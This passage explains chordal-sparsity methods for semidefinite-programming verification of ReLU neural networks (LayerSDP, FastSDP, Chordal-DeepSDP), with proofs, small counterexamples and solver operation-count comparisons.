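Batten and colleagues replace the lifted matrix $P$ with $L$ smaller matrices. The matrix $P_i$ stands for $v_iv_i^\top$ with $v_i = (1, x_i, x_{i+1})$, so it holds the constant and two consecutive layers. Write $s_{i+1} = (1, x_{i+1})$ for the part that $P_i$ shares with $P_{i+1}$. The relaxation, LayerSDP, is

$$\begin{aligned}
\min_{P_0, \ldots, P_{L-1}}\;\; & c^\top P_{L-1}[x_L] + c_0 \\
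\text{s.t.}\;\; & P_i[x_{i+1}] \ge 0, \quad P_i[x_{i+1}] \ge W_i P_i[x_i] + b_i, \\
& \mathrm{diag}\big(P_i[x_{i+1}x_{i+1}^\top] - W_i P_i[x_i x_{i+1}^\top]\big) = b_i \odot P_i[x_{i+1}], \\
& \mathrm{diag}\big(P_i[x_i x_i^\top]\big) \le (l_i + u_i) \odot P_i[x_i] - l_i \odot u_i, \\
& P_i[x_{i+1}] \le k_i \odot \big(W_i P_i[x_i] + b_i - \hat l_{i+1}\big) + \mathrm{ReLU}(\hat l_{i+1}), \\
& P_i[1] = 1, \quad P_i \succeq 0, \\
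& P_i[s_{i+1}s_{i+1}^\top] = P_{i+1}[s_{i+1}s_{i+1}^\top].
\end{aligned}$$

The last line applies for $i = 0, \ldots, L-2$ and the others for $i = 0, \ldots, L-1$.

The first three lines of constraints come from SDP-IP, copied into the block for the layers they involve. The fourth is the upper edge of the triangle relaxation, where $\hat l_{i+1}$ is a lower bound on the values entering the ReLUs and $k_i$ is the slope of the edge. Batten and colleagues call these inequalities linear cuts because they cut away part of the relaxed feasible set. The last line gives the consistency constraints for every neuron in the shared layer and every product of two neurons in it.

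### Why the optimum does not move

Proposition 3 of the paper shows that LayerSDP has the same optimal value as an undivided program with one large matrix and the same constraints, including the linear cuts.

For one direction, take any feasible $P$ for the undivided program and let $P_i$ be its block for the constant, layer $i$ and layer $i+1$. The blocks are PSD, they agree on shared entries because they come from the same matrix, and they give the same objective value. So LayerSDP's minimum is no higher than that of the undivided program.

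For the other direction we have to glue feasible blocks back into one matrix. Batten and colleagues apply the completion theorem to a chain of layers. For a chain there is also an explicit formula, which makes it easier to see what the consistency constraints do. With the rows in the order $x_0, s_1$ for the first block and $s_1, x_2$ for the second, write

$$P_0 = \begin{bmatrix} A & E \\ E^\top & S \end{bmatrix}, \qquad P_1 = \begin{bmatrix} S & F \\ F^\top & C \end{bmatrix}.$$

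Consistency means that the same $S$ appears in both. The products of layer 0 with layer 2 are missing, and we fill them in with $E S^+ F$, where $S^+$ is the inverse of $S$, or its pseudoinverse if $S$ is singular. The glued matrix then splits as

$$\begin{bmatrix} A & E & ES^+F \\ E^\top & S & F \\ F^\top S^+E^\top & F^\top & C \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} E \\ S \\ F^\top \end{bmatrix} S^+ \begin{bmatrix} E \\ S \\ F^\top \end{bmatrix}^\top + \begin{bmatrix} A - ES^+E^\top & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & C - F^\top S^+F \end{bmatrix}.$$

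The first term on the right is PSD because $S^+$ is. In the second term, $A - ES^+E^\top$ and $C - F^\top S^+F$ are the Schur complements of $S$ in $P_0$ and $P_1$. Both are PSD because $P_0$ and $P_1$ are, so the glued matrix is a sum of PSD terms and is itself PSD. We can attach $P_2$ along layer 2 in the same way, then $P_3$ along layer 3, and so on until one matrix covers the network.

None of this changes an entry inside a block, and the constraints and the objective use no other entries. The glued matrix is therefore feasible for the undivided program with the same objective value, which proves the equality. For the one-neuron-per-layer network whose worst matrix the previous sections computed, the formula gives

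$$\begin{bmatrix} \tfrac14 & \tfrac14 \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} 1 & \tfrac14 \\ \tfrac14 & \tfrac14 \end{bmatrix}^{-1} \begin{bmatrix} \tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac14 \end{bmatrix} = -\tfrac14,$$

which is the value that the completion theorem required there.

The proof uses no special property of ReLUs, so it works for any constraints that each involve only variables from one block. It also works for coarser splits. Batten and colleagues remark that putting the first three layers into a single block, for example, would give the same optimum. The choice of split affects only the solver's workload, since larger blocks need fewer consistency constraints.

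### The extra tightness comes from the cuts

Splitting SDP-IP without adding constraints gives exactly the same bound as SDP-IP. The new formulation's improvement comes entirely from the linear cuts, so the abstract's claim that chordal decomposition makes it provably tighter than earlier formulations is misleading if taken literally.

Proposition 1 covers the cuts. Let $\gamma_{\text{cut}}$ be the optimum of the undivided program with the cuts, $\gamma_{\text{IP}}$ that of SDP-IP and $\gamma_{\text{LP}}$ that of the triangle relaxation. Then

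$$\gamma^\star \ge \gamma_{\text{cut}} \ge \max(\gamma_{\text{IP}}, \gamma_{\text{LP}}).$$

Adding constraints to a minimisation cannot lower its value, so $\gamma_{\text{cut}} \ge \gamma_{\text{IP}}$. The single-neuron entries $P[x_i]$ of any feasible $P$ satisfy every constraint of the LP and give the same objective, so the LP's minimum cannot be higher than $\gamma_{\text{cut}}$. Together with Proposition 3, this shows that LayerSDP's bound is at least as high as those of SDP-IP and the LP. If LayerSDP then certifies an image that SDP-IP does not, the difference comes from the cuts or from the solver's numerical accuracy. Measuring the effect of splitting alone would require comparing two programs with the same cuts.

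The cuts also shrink the blocks slightly. If precomputed bounds show that a neuron is always off, the cut forces its entry to zero, and Batten and colleagues prove that deleting its row and column from the PSD matrix does not change the optimum.

### FastSDP and a network where it loses

The number of consistency constraints grows with the square of the layer width, because they cover all products of two neurons in the shared layer. The same paper therefore proposes FastSDP, which keeps only

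$$P_i[x_{i+1}] = P_{i+1}[x_{i+1}], \qquad i = 0, \ldots, L-2.$$

Blocks must agree on each neuron but may disagree on squares and products. This is still a valid relaxation, since dropping constraints can only lower the minimum. It is also never worse than the LP: the single-neuron entries still agree across blocks, so together they form a feasible point of the LP. Batten and colleagues thus obtain

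$$\gamma^\star \ge \gamma_{\text{LayerSDP}} \ge \gamma_{\text{FastSDP}} \ge \gamma_{\text{LP}}.$$

But the gluing argument fails for FastSDP, because its two blocks no longer contain the same $S$. A small network shows the damage. Let the input $x_0$ lie between 0 and 1, and let the first hidden layer have two identical neurons:

$$a = \max(x_0, 0), \quad b = \max(x_0, 0), \quad x_2 = \max(a - b,\, 0), \quad \text{output} = \tfrac38 - x_2.$$

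Since $a = b$, the output is always $\tfrac38$. Interval arithmetic misses the connection and lets $a - b$ range from $-1$ to $1$.

The following two blocks are feasible in FastSDP. $P_0$ is the average over the real forward passes for $x_0 = 0$ and $x_0 = 1$, in which $a$ and $b$ are both 0 or both 1. $P_1$ is the average over the vectors $(a, b, x_2) = (1, 0, 1)$ and $(0, 1, 0)$, in which the last neuron has the correct value for its inputs but $a$ and $b$ are opposites. The entries for $a$ and $b$ are $\tfrac12$ in both blocks, and FastSDP requires only these entries to match. The entry for $x_2$ is also $\tfrac12$, so the bound is at most $\tfrac38 - \tfrac12 = -\tfrac18$, and the cut $x_2 \le \tfrac12(a - b + 1)$ stops it from falling further.

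The entry for the product $ab$ is $\tfrac12$ in $P_0$ and $0$ in $P_1$. The two blocks have the same entries for $a^2$ and $b^2$, so requiring the diagonals to match as well would not have helped.

LayerSDP rules this out. Write $P_0[(a-b)^2]$ for $P_0[a^2] - 2P_0[ab] + P_0[b^2]$, and likewise for other squares. A PSD matrix makes every such expression nonnegative. Two squares are enough:

$$\begin{aligned}
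0 &\le P_0\big[(a + b - x_0 - \tfrac12)^2\big] \le \tfrac14 - P_0[(a-b)^2], \\
0 &\le P_1\big[(x_2 - \tfrac12(a-b) - \tfrac14)^2\big] = \tfrac14 P_1[(a-b)^2] - \tfrac12 P_1[x_2] + \tfrac1{16}.
\end{aligned}$$

The first line follows from the ReLU equations for $a$ and $b$, the input interval, and the fact that $a$, $b$ and $x_0$ all have equal entries once the cuts are in place. The second uses the ReLU equation for $x_2$. By the first line, $P_0[(a-b)^2] \le \tfrac14$. By consistency, the same bound holds for $P_1$, so the second line gives $P_1[x_2] \le \tfrac14$. The output is therefore at least $\tfrac18$, and LayerSDP certifies the network. The average of $(x_0, a, b, x_2) = (1, 1, \tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ and $(0, 0, \tfrac12, 0)$ is feasible and attains this bound.

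SDP-IP also reaches $\tfrac18$, without the cuts. If we keep the terms that the cuts would cancel, the same two squares give $P[x_2] \le \tfrac14 + P[x_0] - P[b]$, and the ReLU constraints imply $P[b] \ge P[x_0]$. The table lists this network beside the earlier one, in which $x_2 = \max(-4x_1, 0)$.

| Network | True minimum | SDP-IP | LayerSDP | FastSDP | Triangle LP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron per layer | $\tfrac14$ | $-\tfrac14$ | $\tfrac14$ | $\tfrac14$ | $\tfrac14$ |
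| Two identical neurons | $\tfrac38$ | $\tfrac18$ | $\tfrac18$ | $-\tfrac18$ | $-\tfrac18$ |

FastSDP gives a tighter bound than SDP-IP on one network and a looser bound on the other, so neither relaxation is always tighter. Batten and colleagues do not claim otherwise. Whether FastSDP's cuts matter more than SDP-IP's full coupling between neurons depends on the network.

### Chordal-DeepSDP

DeepSDP searches for multipliers $\gamma$ that make $Z(\gamma) = Z_{\text{in}} + Z_{\text{ac}} + Z_{\text{out}}$ negative semidefinite. Xue, Lindemann and Alur (2022), in *Parametric Chordal Sparsity for SDP-based Neural Network Verification*, worked out which entries of $Z$ can be non-zero and how to split it. (The paper also circulates without the word "Parametric" in its title.)

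The matrix $Z_{\text{in}} + Z_{\text{ac}}$, which encodes the facts about inputs and activations, has the chain pattern with an arrow. Only the safety property can add non-zero blocks outside this pattern. DeepSDP allows this property to be any quadratic condition on the input $x_0$ and the output $W_Lx_L + b_L$. If the condition multiplies inputs by outputs, $Z_{\text{out}}$ has non-zero blocks in the two corners that pair layer 0 with layer $L$.

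The grid shows the case of four hidden layers. Crosses mark the chain and the arrow, and C marks the corner blocks.

| | $1$ | $x_0$ | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | $x_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1$ | × | × | × | × | × | × |
| $x_0$ | × | × | × | · | · | C |
| $x_1$ | × | × | × | × | · | + |
| $x_2$ | × | · | × | × | × | + |
| $x_3$ | × | · | · | × | × | × |
| $x_4$ | × | C | + | + | × | × |

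With the corners in use, the layers form a ring without a chord, so the pattern needs a chordal extension. Xue and colleagues add the entries marked +, which join the last hidden layer to every other layer. Their Theorem 1 states that the extended graph is chordal and has $L - 1$ maximal cliques,

$$\{1\} \cup \text{layer } i \cup \text{layer } i+1 \cup \text{layer } L, \qquad i = 0, \ldots, L-2.$$

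The first $L$ layers, from 0 to $L-1$, form a chain, which is chordal. We then add the neurons of layer $L$ and the constant one at a time, joining each to every vertex already present. Any cycle of four or more vertices that passes through a new vertex has a chord, because the new vertex is adjacent to all the others. So the graph stays chordal, and each new vertex joins every maximal clique.

Chordal-DeepSDP replaces the condition $Z(\gamma) \preceq 0$ with the requirement that $Z(\gamma)$ be a sum of negative semidefinite pieces, one per clique. Theorem 2 follows from applying the decomposition theorem to $-Z(\gamma)$, and states that multipliers solve DeepSDP exactly when they solve Chordal-DeepSDP together with some choice of pieces. If both programs also minimise the same objective, such as the offset of a plane that bounds the output, their optimal values are equal.

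As with LayerSDP, this equality holds between a program and its own split version. The undivided program in Theorem 2 is DeepSDP without the inequalities that couple arbitrary pairs of neurons. Chordal-DeepSDP gives the same bound as this sparser DeepSDP, but can give a weaker bound than the original DeepSDP.

### Which properties need the corner blocks

Before Xue and colleagues, Newton and Papachristodoulou (2021) split DeepSDP in *Exploiting Sparsity for Neural Network Verification*. They showed that the constraint matrices have a block-arrow pattern and satisfy the conditions for chordal sparsity, and they reported a significant speed-up with no loss of accuracy. Xue and colleagues say that this approach restricts the safety property to conditions on the output and uses the sparsest available description of the activation functions. They give a gain bound as an example of a property it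 cannot handle.

A gain bound does mention the input and the output together, but it never multiplies one by the other. Written as

$$\|f(x_0)\|^2 - \kappa\|x_0\|^2 \le 0,$$

it contains squares and products of outputs, and squares of inputs. Xue and colleagues encode it with a block-diagonal matrix whose blocks are $-\kappa I$ for the input and $I$ for the output. The corner blocks of $Z_{\text{out}}$ are zero, so the gain bound does not close the chain into a ring after all. Restricting the property to outputs alone rules out gain bounds, but the chain pattern itself does not.

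Whenever a property has no product of an input with an output, $Z(\gamma)$ has the chain pattern, which is already chordal. The decomposition theorem then splits $Z(\gamma)$ into the same $L$ blocks that LayerSDP uses, with no loss and without the extra copy of layer $L$ in each block. The paper does not state this result, but it is easy to derive. It covers every half-space property, including the robustness margin, and both kinds of experiment in the paper, since one finds the best offset for a plane that bounds the output and the other bounds the gain.

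Some properties do require the corners. If a network computes the next state of a physical system from the current one, bounding how far the state moves in one step means bounding $\|f(x_0) - x_0\|^2$, which expands to include the term $-2\,x_0^\top f(x_0)$. Requiring that the output not point against the input, $x_0^\top f(x_0) \ge 0$, involves the same product.

### Splitting a second time

Adding layer $L$ to every block is a high price when that layer is wide. Xue and colleagues noticed that most of the added entries are zero in $Z$ anyway, and propose a second decomposition, Chordal-DeepSDP-2. It leaves the piece for $i = 0$ whole, since that piece holds the corner. For $i = 1, \ldots, L-2$ it requires the piece to have the form

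$$Z_i = \begin{bmatrix} (Z_i)_{11} & 0 & (Z_i)_{13} \\ 0 & (Z_i)_{22} & (Z_i)_{23} \\ (Z_i)_{13}^\top & (Z_i)_{23}^\top & (Z_i)_{33} \end{bmatrix},$$

where the first group of rows belongs to layers $i$ and $i+1$, the second to layer $L$ and the last to the constant. This is an arrow, so it splits exactly into a piece for $\{1, \text{layer } i, \text{layer } i+1\}$ and a piece for $\{1, \text{layer } L\}$.

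Theorem 3 shows only that a solution of Chordal-DeepSDP-2 yields a solution of Chordal-DeepSDP. The new method therefore never certifies anything false, but it could miss proofs that Chordal-DeepSDP finds, because requiring the zeros further constrains the pieces. Xue and colleagues conjecture that the two programs are equivalent because they saw no loss of accuracy in their experiments.

The printed formula has a problem at $i = L-2$, at least when $L \ge 3$. Its zeros separate the first group of rows, which belongs to layers $L-2$ and $L-1$, from layer $L$. But the constraints on the last layer's activations put non-zero entries between layers $L-1$ and $L$, and no other piece contains both layers. Read literally, the formula therefore forces those entries of $Z(\gamma)$ to vanish, so the verifier could no longer use the ReLU equations that relate the last hidden layer to the one before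 it. This looks like an indexing error, because an implementation that followed the formula exactly should show a visible loss of accuracy, and the paper reports none. Imposing no zeros on the last piece fixes the problem, and the next two arguments assume this correction.

The conjecture is true for **properties without a product**. Suppose DeepSDP has a solution. By the chain argument, $Z(\gamma)$ splits into one piece for each pair of consecutive layers together with the constant. The piece for layers 0 and 1 fits inside the first block of Chordal-DeepSDP-2, the piece for layers $L-1$ and $L$ fits inside the last block, and every piece in between matches a block exactly. So Chordal-DeepSDP-2 has a solution too. Both kinds of property in the experiments are of this type, which explains why Xue and colleagues saw no loss.

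**Properties with a product.** Here the small blocks leave out the very entries that repaired the ring, so the decomposition theorem offers no guarantee, and the conjecture turns out to fail. Take four hidden layers of one neuron each, with all weights 1 and all biases 0, and let the input lie between $-1$ and $1$. The output is $x_4 = \max(x_0, 0)$. The property to prove is

$$x_0 x_4 \ge -\tfrac12,$$

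which is true with room to spare, because the product is never negative.

DeepSDP can prove it. Give weight $\tfrac12$ to the input fact $1 - x_0^2 \ge 0$, and weights $\tfrac34, 1, \tfrac32, 2$ to the four ReLU facts $x_ix_{i-1} - x_i^2 = 0$. The constants cancel, and the quadratic form of $-Z$ is

$$\tfrac12x_0^2 + x_0x_4 + \tfrac34(x_1^2 - x_1x_0) + (x_2^2 - x_2x_1) + \tfrac32(x_3^2 - x_3x_2) + 2(x_4^2 - x_4x_3).$$

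Eliminating the neurons in order gives the pivots $\tfrac12, \tfrac{15}{32}, \tfrac7{15}, \tfrac{33}{112}$ and $\tfrac{14}{33}$. All are positive, so the form is never negative and the proof is valid. By Theorem 2, Chordal-DeepSDP finds it as well.

Chordal-DeepSDP-2 cannot do this if it uses only the input range and the ReLU facts, whatever weights it gives them. Suppose suitable pieces existed. We evaluate each piece's quadratic form with the constant and all neurons set to 1, except that $x_4 = -1$ in the piece containing $x_0$. We then reverse the signs of all the neurons, evaluate again and average the two values for each piece. Every piece is negative semidefinite, so every average is at most zero, and so is their sum.

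But we can also compute the sum from $Z$. The averaging removes the linear terms, so the sum equals $Z$ with every square set to 1, every product of adjacent layers set to 1, and $x_0x_4$ set to $-1$. (The products $x_1x_4$ and $x_2x_4$ do not matter, because $Z$ is zero there and at most one piece has an entry for each, so that entry is also zero.) The ReLU facts then contribute nothing, and the input facts contribute nothing negative. The safety property enters $Z$ as $-x_0x_4 - \tfrac12$, which equals $\tfrac12$. The sum is therefore at least $\tfrac12$, a contradiction.

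The blocks fail in the same way as FastSDP's did. In every block the values look reasonable, with each neuron equal to its neighbour, and the contradiction appears only on a trip around the whole ring. The best that Chordal-DeepSDP-2 can prove here is $x_0x_4 \ge -1$, from the identity

$$2x_0^2 + 2x_0x_4 + 2\sum_{i=1}^4 (x_i^2 - x_ix_{i-1}) = (x_0 + x_4)^2 + \sum_{i=1}^4 (x_i - x_{i-1})^2,$$

where each square involves only two neighbours on the ring. Interval arithmetic gives the same bound. Interval facts about the hidden neurons, $x_i - x_i^2 \ge 0$, would exclude the values used in the counterexample, so a verifier that has them may lose less on this network, or nothing.

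### Which constraints fit the blocks

Both splits remain exact after adding any constraint whose products involve only variables from two adjacent layers. Xue and colleagues prove this for DeepSDP in their Theorem 4. Constraints on a layer and the one before it, such as interval bounds on each neuron, leave the pattern of $Z$ unchanged, so one can add any number of them. In the gain experiments by Xue and colleagues, combining several kinds of constraints gave tighter bounds than interval constraints alone, while slope constraints alone were too weak to give any bound.

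*Tight Neural Network Verification via Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Reformulations* (Lan, Lomuscio and Zheng, 2022) tightens the layer-wise relaxation further with products of linear inequalities. If $p \ge 0$ and $q \ge 0$ are valid, so is $pq \ge 0$, which becomes a linear constraint on matrix entries after lifting. If both inequalities involve the same pair of layers, their product fits inside one block. There are many such products, so the algorithm adds them step by step. According to the abstract, the result was the tightest SDP relaxation for ReLU networks in the literature at the time.

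The gluing argument still applies when linear constraints connect neurons in distant layers. For example, $x_0 + x_5 \le 1$, where $x_0$ and $x_5$ are single neurons in layers 0 and 5, uses only entries in the row of the constant, which the blocks already contain. A product of neurons from distant layers, however, uses an entry outside the chain's sparsity pattern, so the same argument does not apply.

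The inequalities that Fazlyab and colleagues use to couple pairs of neurons do contain distant products. Take two neurons with the same activation function, inputs $z$ and $z'$, and outputs $x$ and $x'$. If the slope of the function is always between 0 and 1, then

$$(x - x')\big((z - z') - (x - x')\big) \ge 0.$$

Since $z$ is a combination of neurons one layer back, the term $x'z$ can span two or more layers. One version of the paper by Xue and colleagues controls this with a parameter $\beta$. It lists all hidden neurons in order and allows the inequality only for pairs at most $\beta$ places apart. With $\beta = 0$ there are no pairs and the chain pattern returns. Each increase of one lets every diagonal block grow by one neuron, and the largest value, one less than the number of hidden neurons, restores the original DeepSDP with every pair. A larger $\beta$ never worsens the bound, but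 it enlarges the blocks until the problem can no longer be split.

Skip connections, which feed a layer's values into a later layer as well as the next one, change the pattern through the network's architecture. Suppose layer $j$ receives values from layer $i$ in addition to layer $j-1$. The ReLU equation for layer $j$ then contains products of $x_j$ and $x_i$. If the connection skips a single layer, so that $j = i+2$, the three layers merge into one block and the pattern remains chordal. A longer connection creates a cycle of four or more layers, so the guarantee no longer holds. Carrying layer $i$ through every block up to layer $j$, as Chordal-DeepSDP does with layer $L$, restores the guarantee but adds a third layer to each of those blocks. A network with many long, overlapping connections would need several extra layers in each block.

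## Operation counts: what splitting saves and what it adds

Counting the arithmetic operations in one solver step shows which networks should benefit from splitting, and for which the consistency constraints may add more work than the smaller matrices save.

### One step of an interior-point method

Suppose the unknown matrix has side $n$ and must satisfy $m$ linear equations. Inequalities count as equations here, because the solver gives each one a slack variable. At every Newton step the solver factorises the current matrix, which takes on the order of $n^3$ operations. It then eliminates the matrix from the Newton equations, which leaves a linear system

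$$H\,\Delta y = g$$

with one row per equation, called the Schur complement system. Each entry of $H$ combines the coefficient matrices of two equations with the current matrix.

For classical interior-point methods, Zheng and colleagues give the cost of a step as

$$O(n^3m + n^2m^2 + m^3) \text{ time} \quad \text{and} \quad O(n^2 + m^2) \text{ memory}.$$

The term $n^3m$ covers multiplying each of the $m$ coefficient matrices by matrices of side $n$, $n^2m^2$ covers combining the results in pairs to fill $H$, and $m^3$ covers factorising $H$. If the problem has several blocks, the terms containing $n$ apply to each block separately and involve only the equations that use that block, but $H$ still has a row for every equation in the problem.

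### The saving grows with depth

The simplest way to measure what splitting saves is to compare the sum of the cubes of the block sides with the cube of the undivided matrix's side. The table does this for three networks, before any neurons are pruned. Two are digit classifiers that Batten and colleagues tested, each with 784 input pixels. The third comes from Xue and colleagues, who trained a network to predict the next state of a cart balancing a pole, then chained copies of the network to simulate several time steps. Ten steps give 40 hidden layers.

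| Inputs | Hidden layers | Undivided side | Block sides | Sum of cubes falls by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784 | 2 of 64 | 913 | 849 and 129 | 1.2 times |
| 784 | 9 of 200 | 2,585 | 985 and eight of 401 | 12 times |
| 4 | 40 of 40 | 1,605 | 85 and thirty-eight of 121 | 61 times |

The two-layer network gains almost nothing from splitting because all 784 inputs stay in one block, which accounts for more than 99% of the remaining sum. The nine-layer network has the same problem to a lesser degree, with 65% of its sum in the input block.

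If we ignore the inputs and give all $L$ hidden layers the same width $w$, the undivided side is about $Lw$ and each of the roughly $L$ blocks has side $2w$. The saving is then

$$\frac{(Lw)^3}{L\,(2w)^3} = \frac{L^2}{8}.$$

The factor by which splitting reduces the operation count grows with the square of the depth and doesn't depend on the width. Doubling every layer's width multiplies the count by eight for both the undivided matrix and the blocks, so their ratio stays the same. Xue and colleagues list as a limitation that their method does not decompose wide layers.

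The last row of the table uses the blocks of Chordal-DeepSDP, each of which includes a copy of the last hidden layer. With three layers per block, the formula becomes $L^2/27$, or about 59 for 40 layers. If the property has no term that multiplies an input by an output, the copy isn't needed. Blocks of side 81 then suffice, and the sum of cubes falls by a factor of about 200. Chordal-DeepSDP-2 gets most of this extra saving, with a factor of about 170 if its last piece stays whole.

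### The price in equations

LayerSDP needs one consistency equation for each distinct entry that two neighbouring blocks share. For a shared layer of width $w$, that makes

$$\tfrac12 (w+1)(w+2)$$

equations, which is 861 for 40 neurons and 20,301 for 200. FastSDP, which drops the equations for products, needs only about 200 for a layer of 200.

In the nine-layer network, the undivided program with the linear cuts has 9,585 equations: four for each of the 1,800 hidden neurons (three for the ReLU and one for the cut), 2,384 for the interval bounds and one for the constant. LayerSDP adds eight sets of 20,301 equations, one set for each shared layer. The next table applies the formula for the number of operations per step to these counts.

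| Relaxation | Equations | Bound on operations per step |
|---|---|---|
| Undivided, with cuts | 9,585 | $7.8 \times 10^{14}$ |
| LayerSDP | 171,993 | $7.6 \times 10^{15}$ |
| FastSDP | 11,185 | $9.3 \times 10^{12}$ |

By this count, each step of LayerSDP takes about ten times as many operations as a step of the undivided program, while each step of FastSDP takes about one-eightieth as many. Zheng and colleagues warn more generally that the consistency constraints can enlarge the Schur complement system enough to offset the benefit of the small blocks.

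The formula overstates LayerSDP's operation count because it treats every coefficient matrix as dense, whereas a consistency equation involves just one entry from each of two blocks. Many entries of $H$ are also zero, since two equations produce a non-zero entry only if they share a block. The equations for layer 1 share a block with those for layer 2, for example, but not with those for layer 3. However, the equations for any one shared layer all produce non-zero entries with one another, so the solver still has to factorise dense groups of 20,301 rows. Each group takes about 9.5 times as many operations as the whole 9,585-row system of the undivided program.

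Storing half of the symmetric matrix $H$ at eight bytes per number takes about 118 GB of memory if the matrix is dense, and about 36 GB if the solver stores only the entries that can be non-zero. Batten and colleagues solved this network on a machine with 32 GB, so their solver presumably received a much smaller problem, after they had pruned neurons that are always off and balanced the blocks against the equations.

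A shared layer of width $w$ adds about $w^2/2$ rows to the equations, and factorising these rows takes about $w^6/8$ operations, so the work per layer grows with the sixth power of the width and the memory with the fourth. Pruning half the neurons from every layer would cut this part of the work by a factor of 64. Pruning could therefore account for a large part of any measured speed-up, and a timing comparison that prunes only the split version does not isolate the effect of splitting.

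Splitting suits the cart-pole network far better, because a shared layer of 40 needs only 861 equations, and a dense group of that size takes little computation to factorise. Deep, narrow networks benefit from the small blocks, and the equations add little work.

### Merging blocks

Merging neighbouring blocks leaves the optimum unchanged and trades consistency equations for larger matrices. For the nine-layer network, we can keep the input block and merge the other eight in steps:

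| Block sides | Sum of cubes falls by | Consistency equations |
|---|---|---|
| 985, eight of 401 | 12 times | 162,408 |
| 985, four of 601 | 9.5 times | 81,204 |
| 985, two of 1,001 | 5.8 times | 40,602 |
| 985, one of 1,801 | 2.5 times | 20,301 |
| 2,585 | – | 0 |

Merging blocks in pairs halves the number of equations and loses only a fifth of the saving in the sum of cubed block sizes. This is probably worthwhile for an interior-point method.

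Software can do this automatically. The *User's Manual for SparseCoLO* (2009) describes a Matlab package with four conversion methods, two for programs whose unknown is a sparse matrix and two for sparse LMIs. Batten and colleagues used one of the package's subroutines to balance block size against the number of equations, so the blocks their solver received may differ from the layer pairs in the published relaxation.

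The best balance depends on the algorithm. COSMO, an open-source solver that Newton and Papachristodoulou mention for its clique merging, uses an operator-splitting method instead of interior-point steps. Such methods alternate between solving a linear system and projecting each block onto the PSD matrices, which means setting its negative eigenvalues to zero. The system's coefficients don't change between steps, so the solver can factorise it once and reuse the result. But it must repeat the projections at every step, and each takes a number of operations proportional to the cube of the block's side.

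For such a solver, a sensible test for merging two blocks is whether the cube of the merged side is smaller than the sum of the two separate cubes. Two blocks of side 401 that merge into one of side 601 fail this test, because $601^3$ is about 217 million and $2 \times 401^3$ is about 129 million. Merging them might still help an interior-point solver, because it removes 20,301 equations.

### Splitting the input layer

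The large input block can be avoided with the following split, which none of the verification papers discussed so far describes. The split follows from the constraints of SDP-IP, which never multiply two neurons of the same layer. The linear cuts contain no products, so the product of two different inputs is a free entry of $P$ with or without the cuts.

If we add edges between all the neurons of layer 1, the neighbours of each input are layer 1 and the constant, and these all have edges to one another. Every input neuron is then simplicial even without edges to the other inputs. The graph is chordal, and in place of one large input clique it has one clique per input $x_j$:

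$$\{1,\, x_j\} \cup \text{layer } 1.$$

Splitting leaves the bound exactly the same, by the completion theorem. For the two-layer network, it replaces the single 849 × 849 block with 784 blocks of size 66 × 66.

The drawback is that all these blocks contain the whole of layer 1, and their entries for it must match. Zheng and colleagues note that it is enough to link the cliques in a tree, rather than compare every pair. Here the tree has 784 links of 2,145 equations each, or 1,681,680 equations in total. If $H$ were dense, storing half of it would take about 11 terabytes.

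Grouping the inputs works much better. The table gives the sum of cubes for the two-layer network with different numbers of inputs per block. Each sum includes the unchanged block of side 129.

| Inputs per block | Input blocks | Side | Sum of cubes falls by | Consistency equations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784 | 1 | 849 | 1.2 times | 2,145 |
| 196 | 4 | 261 | 10 times | 8,580 |
| 98 | 8 | 163 | 21 times | 17,160 |
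| 28 | 28 | 93 | 31 times | 60,060 |
| 1 | 784 | 66 | 3.3 times | 1,681,680 |

The sum of cubes is smallest when each block has about half as many inputs as layer 1 has neurons. With fewer inputs per block, the solver mostly handles copies of layer 1. In the nine-layer network, where layer 1 has 200 neurons, splitting the inputs into groups of 98 would raise the overall saving from a factor of 12 to a factor of 24, but separating every input would reduce it to a factor of 2.5.

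For an interior-point method, the added equations may outweigh these savings. The undivided two-layer program has only 1,361 equations, so even the 17,160 for groups of 98 would dominate the work in each step. An operator-splitting solver is a better candidate because its operation count comes mainly from the cubes. The split also rules out some ways of tightening the bound. The products of linear inequalities that Lan and colleagues add can contain products of two inputs, which fit into the layer-wise block but not into these smaller ones.

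DeepSDP allows the same split when the input set is a box and the lower bound on the activation function's slope is 0. In the matrix that Xue and colleagues use for slopes between $a$ and $b$, the term that produces products of two inputs has the factor $ab$. This term is zero for the usual bounds of 0 and 1, but would be nonzero if tighter bounds made $a$ positive.

Existing tools could plausibly find this split, but only if they work with individual entries of the matrix rather than whole layers. Zheng and colleagues mention a common heuristic for chordal extensions, minimum-degree ordering, which repeatedly eliminates a vertex with few neighbours. In the two-layer network, an input has 65 neighbours and a neuron in layer 1 has 849, so the heuristic would start with the inputs and produce the small cliques, which the tool could then merge into groups. It would split the last hidden layer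 in the same way.

The rule that Newton and Papachristodoulou use also misses it. Their method may multiply constraints by polynomials, so they connect any two variables that appear in the same constraint, even if the constraint never multiplies them together. For a neuron $x_k$ in layer 1, the inequality $x_k \ge \sum_j W_{kj}x_j + b_k$ contains every input $x_j$, so it joins the whole input layer into one clique. Their software also exploits term sparsity, which tracks the products that occur and could in principle divide that clique further, but the cliques they describe are layer-wise.

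### What the counts leave out

None of these figures includes the number of steps. In theory, an interior-point method needs at most on the order of $\log(1/\epsilon)$ steps to come within $\epsilon$ of the optimum, and Zheng and colleagues report that tens of steps are usually enough. Operator-splitting methods can need on the order of $1/\epsilon$ steps, so they may still run for a long time even though each step takes little computation. We can't tell from either rate whether the split version of a given problem needs more steps than the undivided one.

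The arrangement of the equations matters as well as their number. The 784 single-input blocks can all be linked to one central block or linked to each other in a chain, with 1,681,680 equations either way. Every equation in the first arrangement involves the central block, so $H$ fills completely, while the chain leaves most of $H$ zero. A solver that uses these zeros would run much faster on the chain.

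Xue and colleagues passed DeepSDP through Dualization.jl, a software package that gives the solver the dual of a problem. DeepSDP often ran more than ten times faster, with the same matrix and no splitting. The speedup surprised them because their solver, MOSEK, already works on a problem and its dual together.

The paper does not give an explanation, but the equation counts suggest one. If the solver accepts only matrices as unknowns, the modelling software has to introduce a new matrix and set each of its entries equal to the matching entry of $-Z(\gamma)$. For the 40-layer cart-pole network, this takes 1,288,815 equations. The dual of DeepSDP has one equation per multiplier, or a few thousand in total. Chordal-DeepSDP needs 157,935 equations to make its pieces add up to $Z(\gamma)$, so splitting removes equations compared with the first formulation of DeepSDP but adds them compared with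 the dual.

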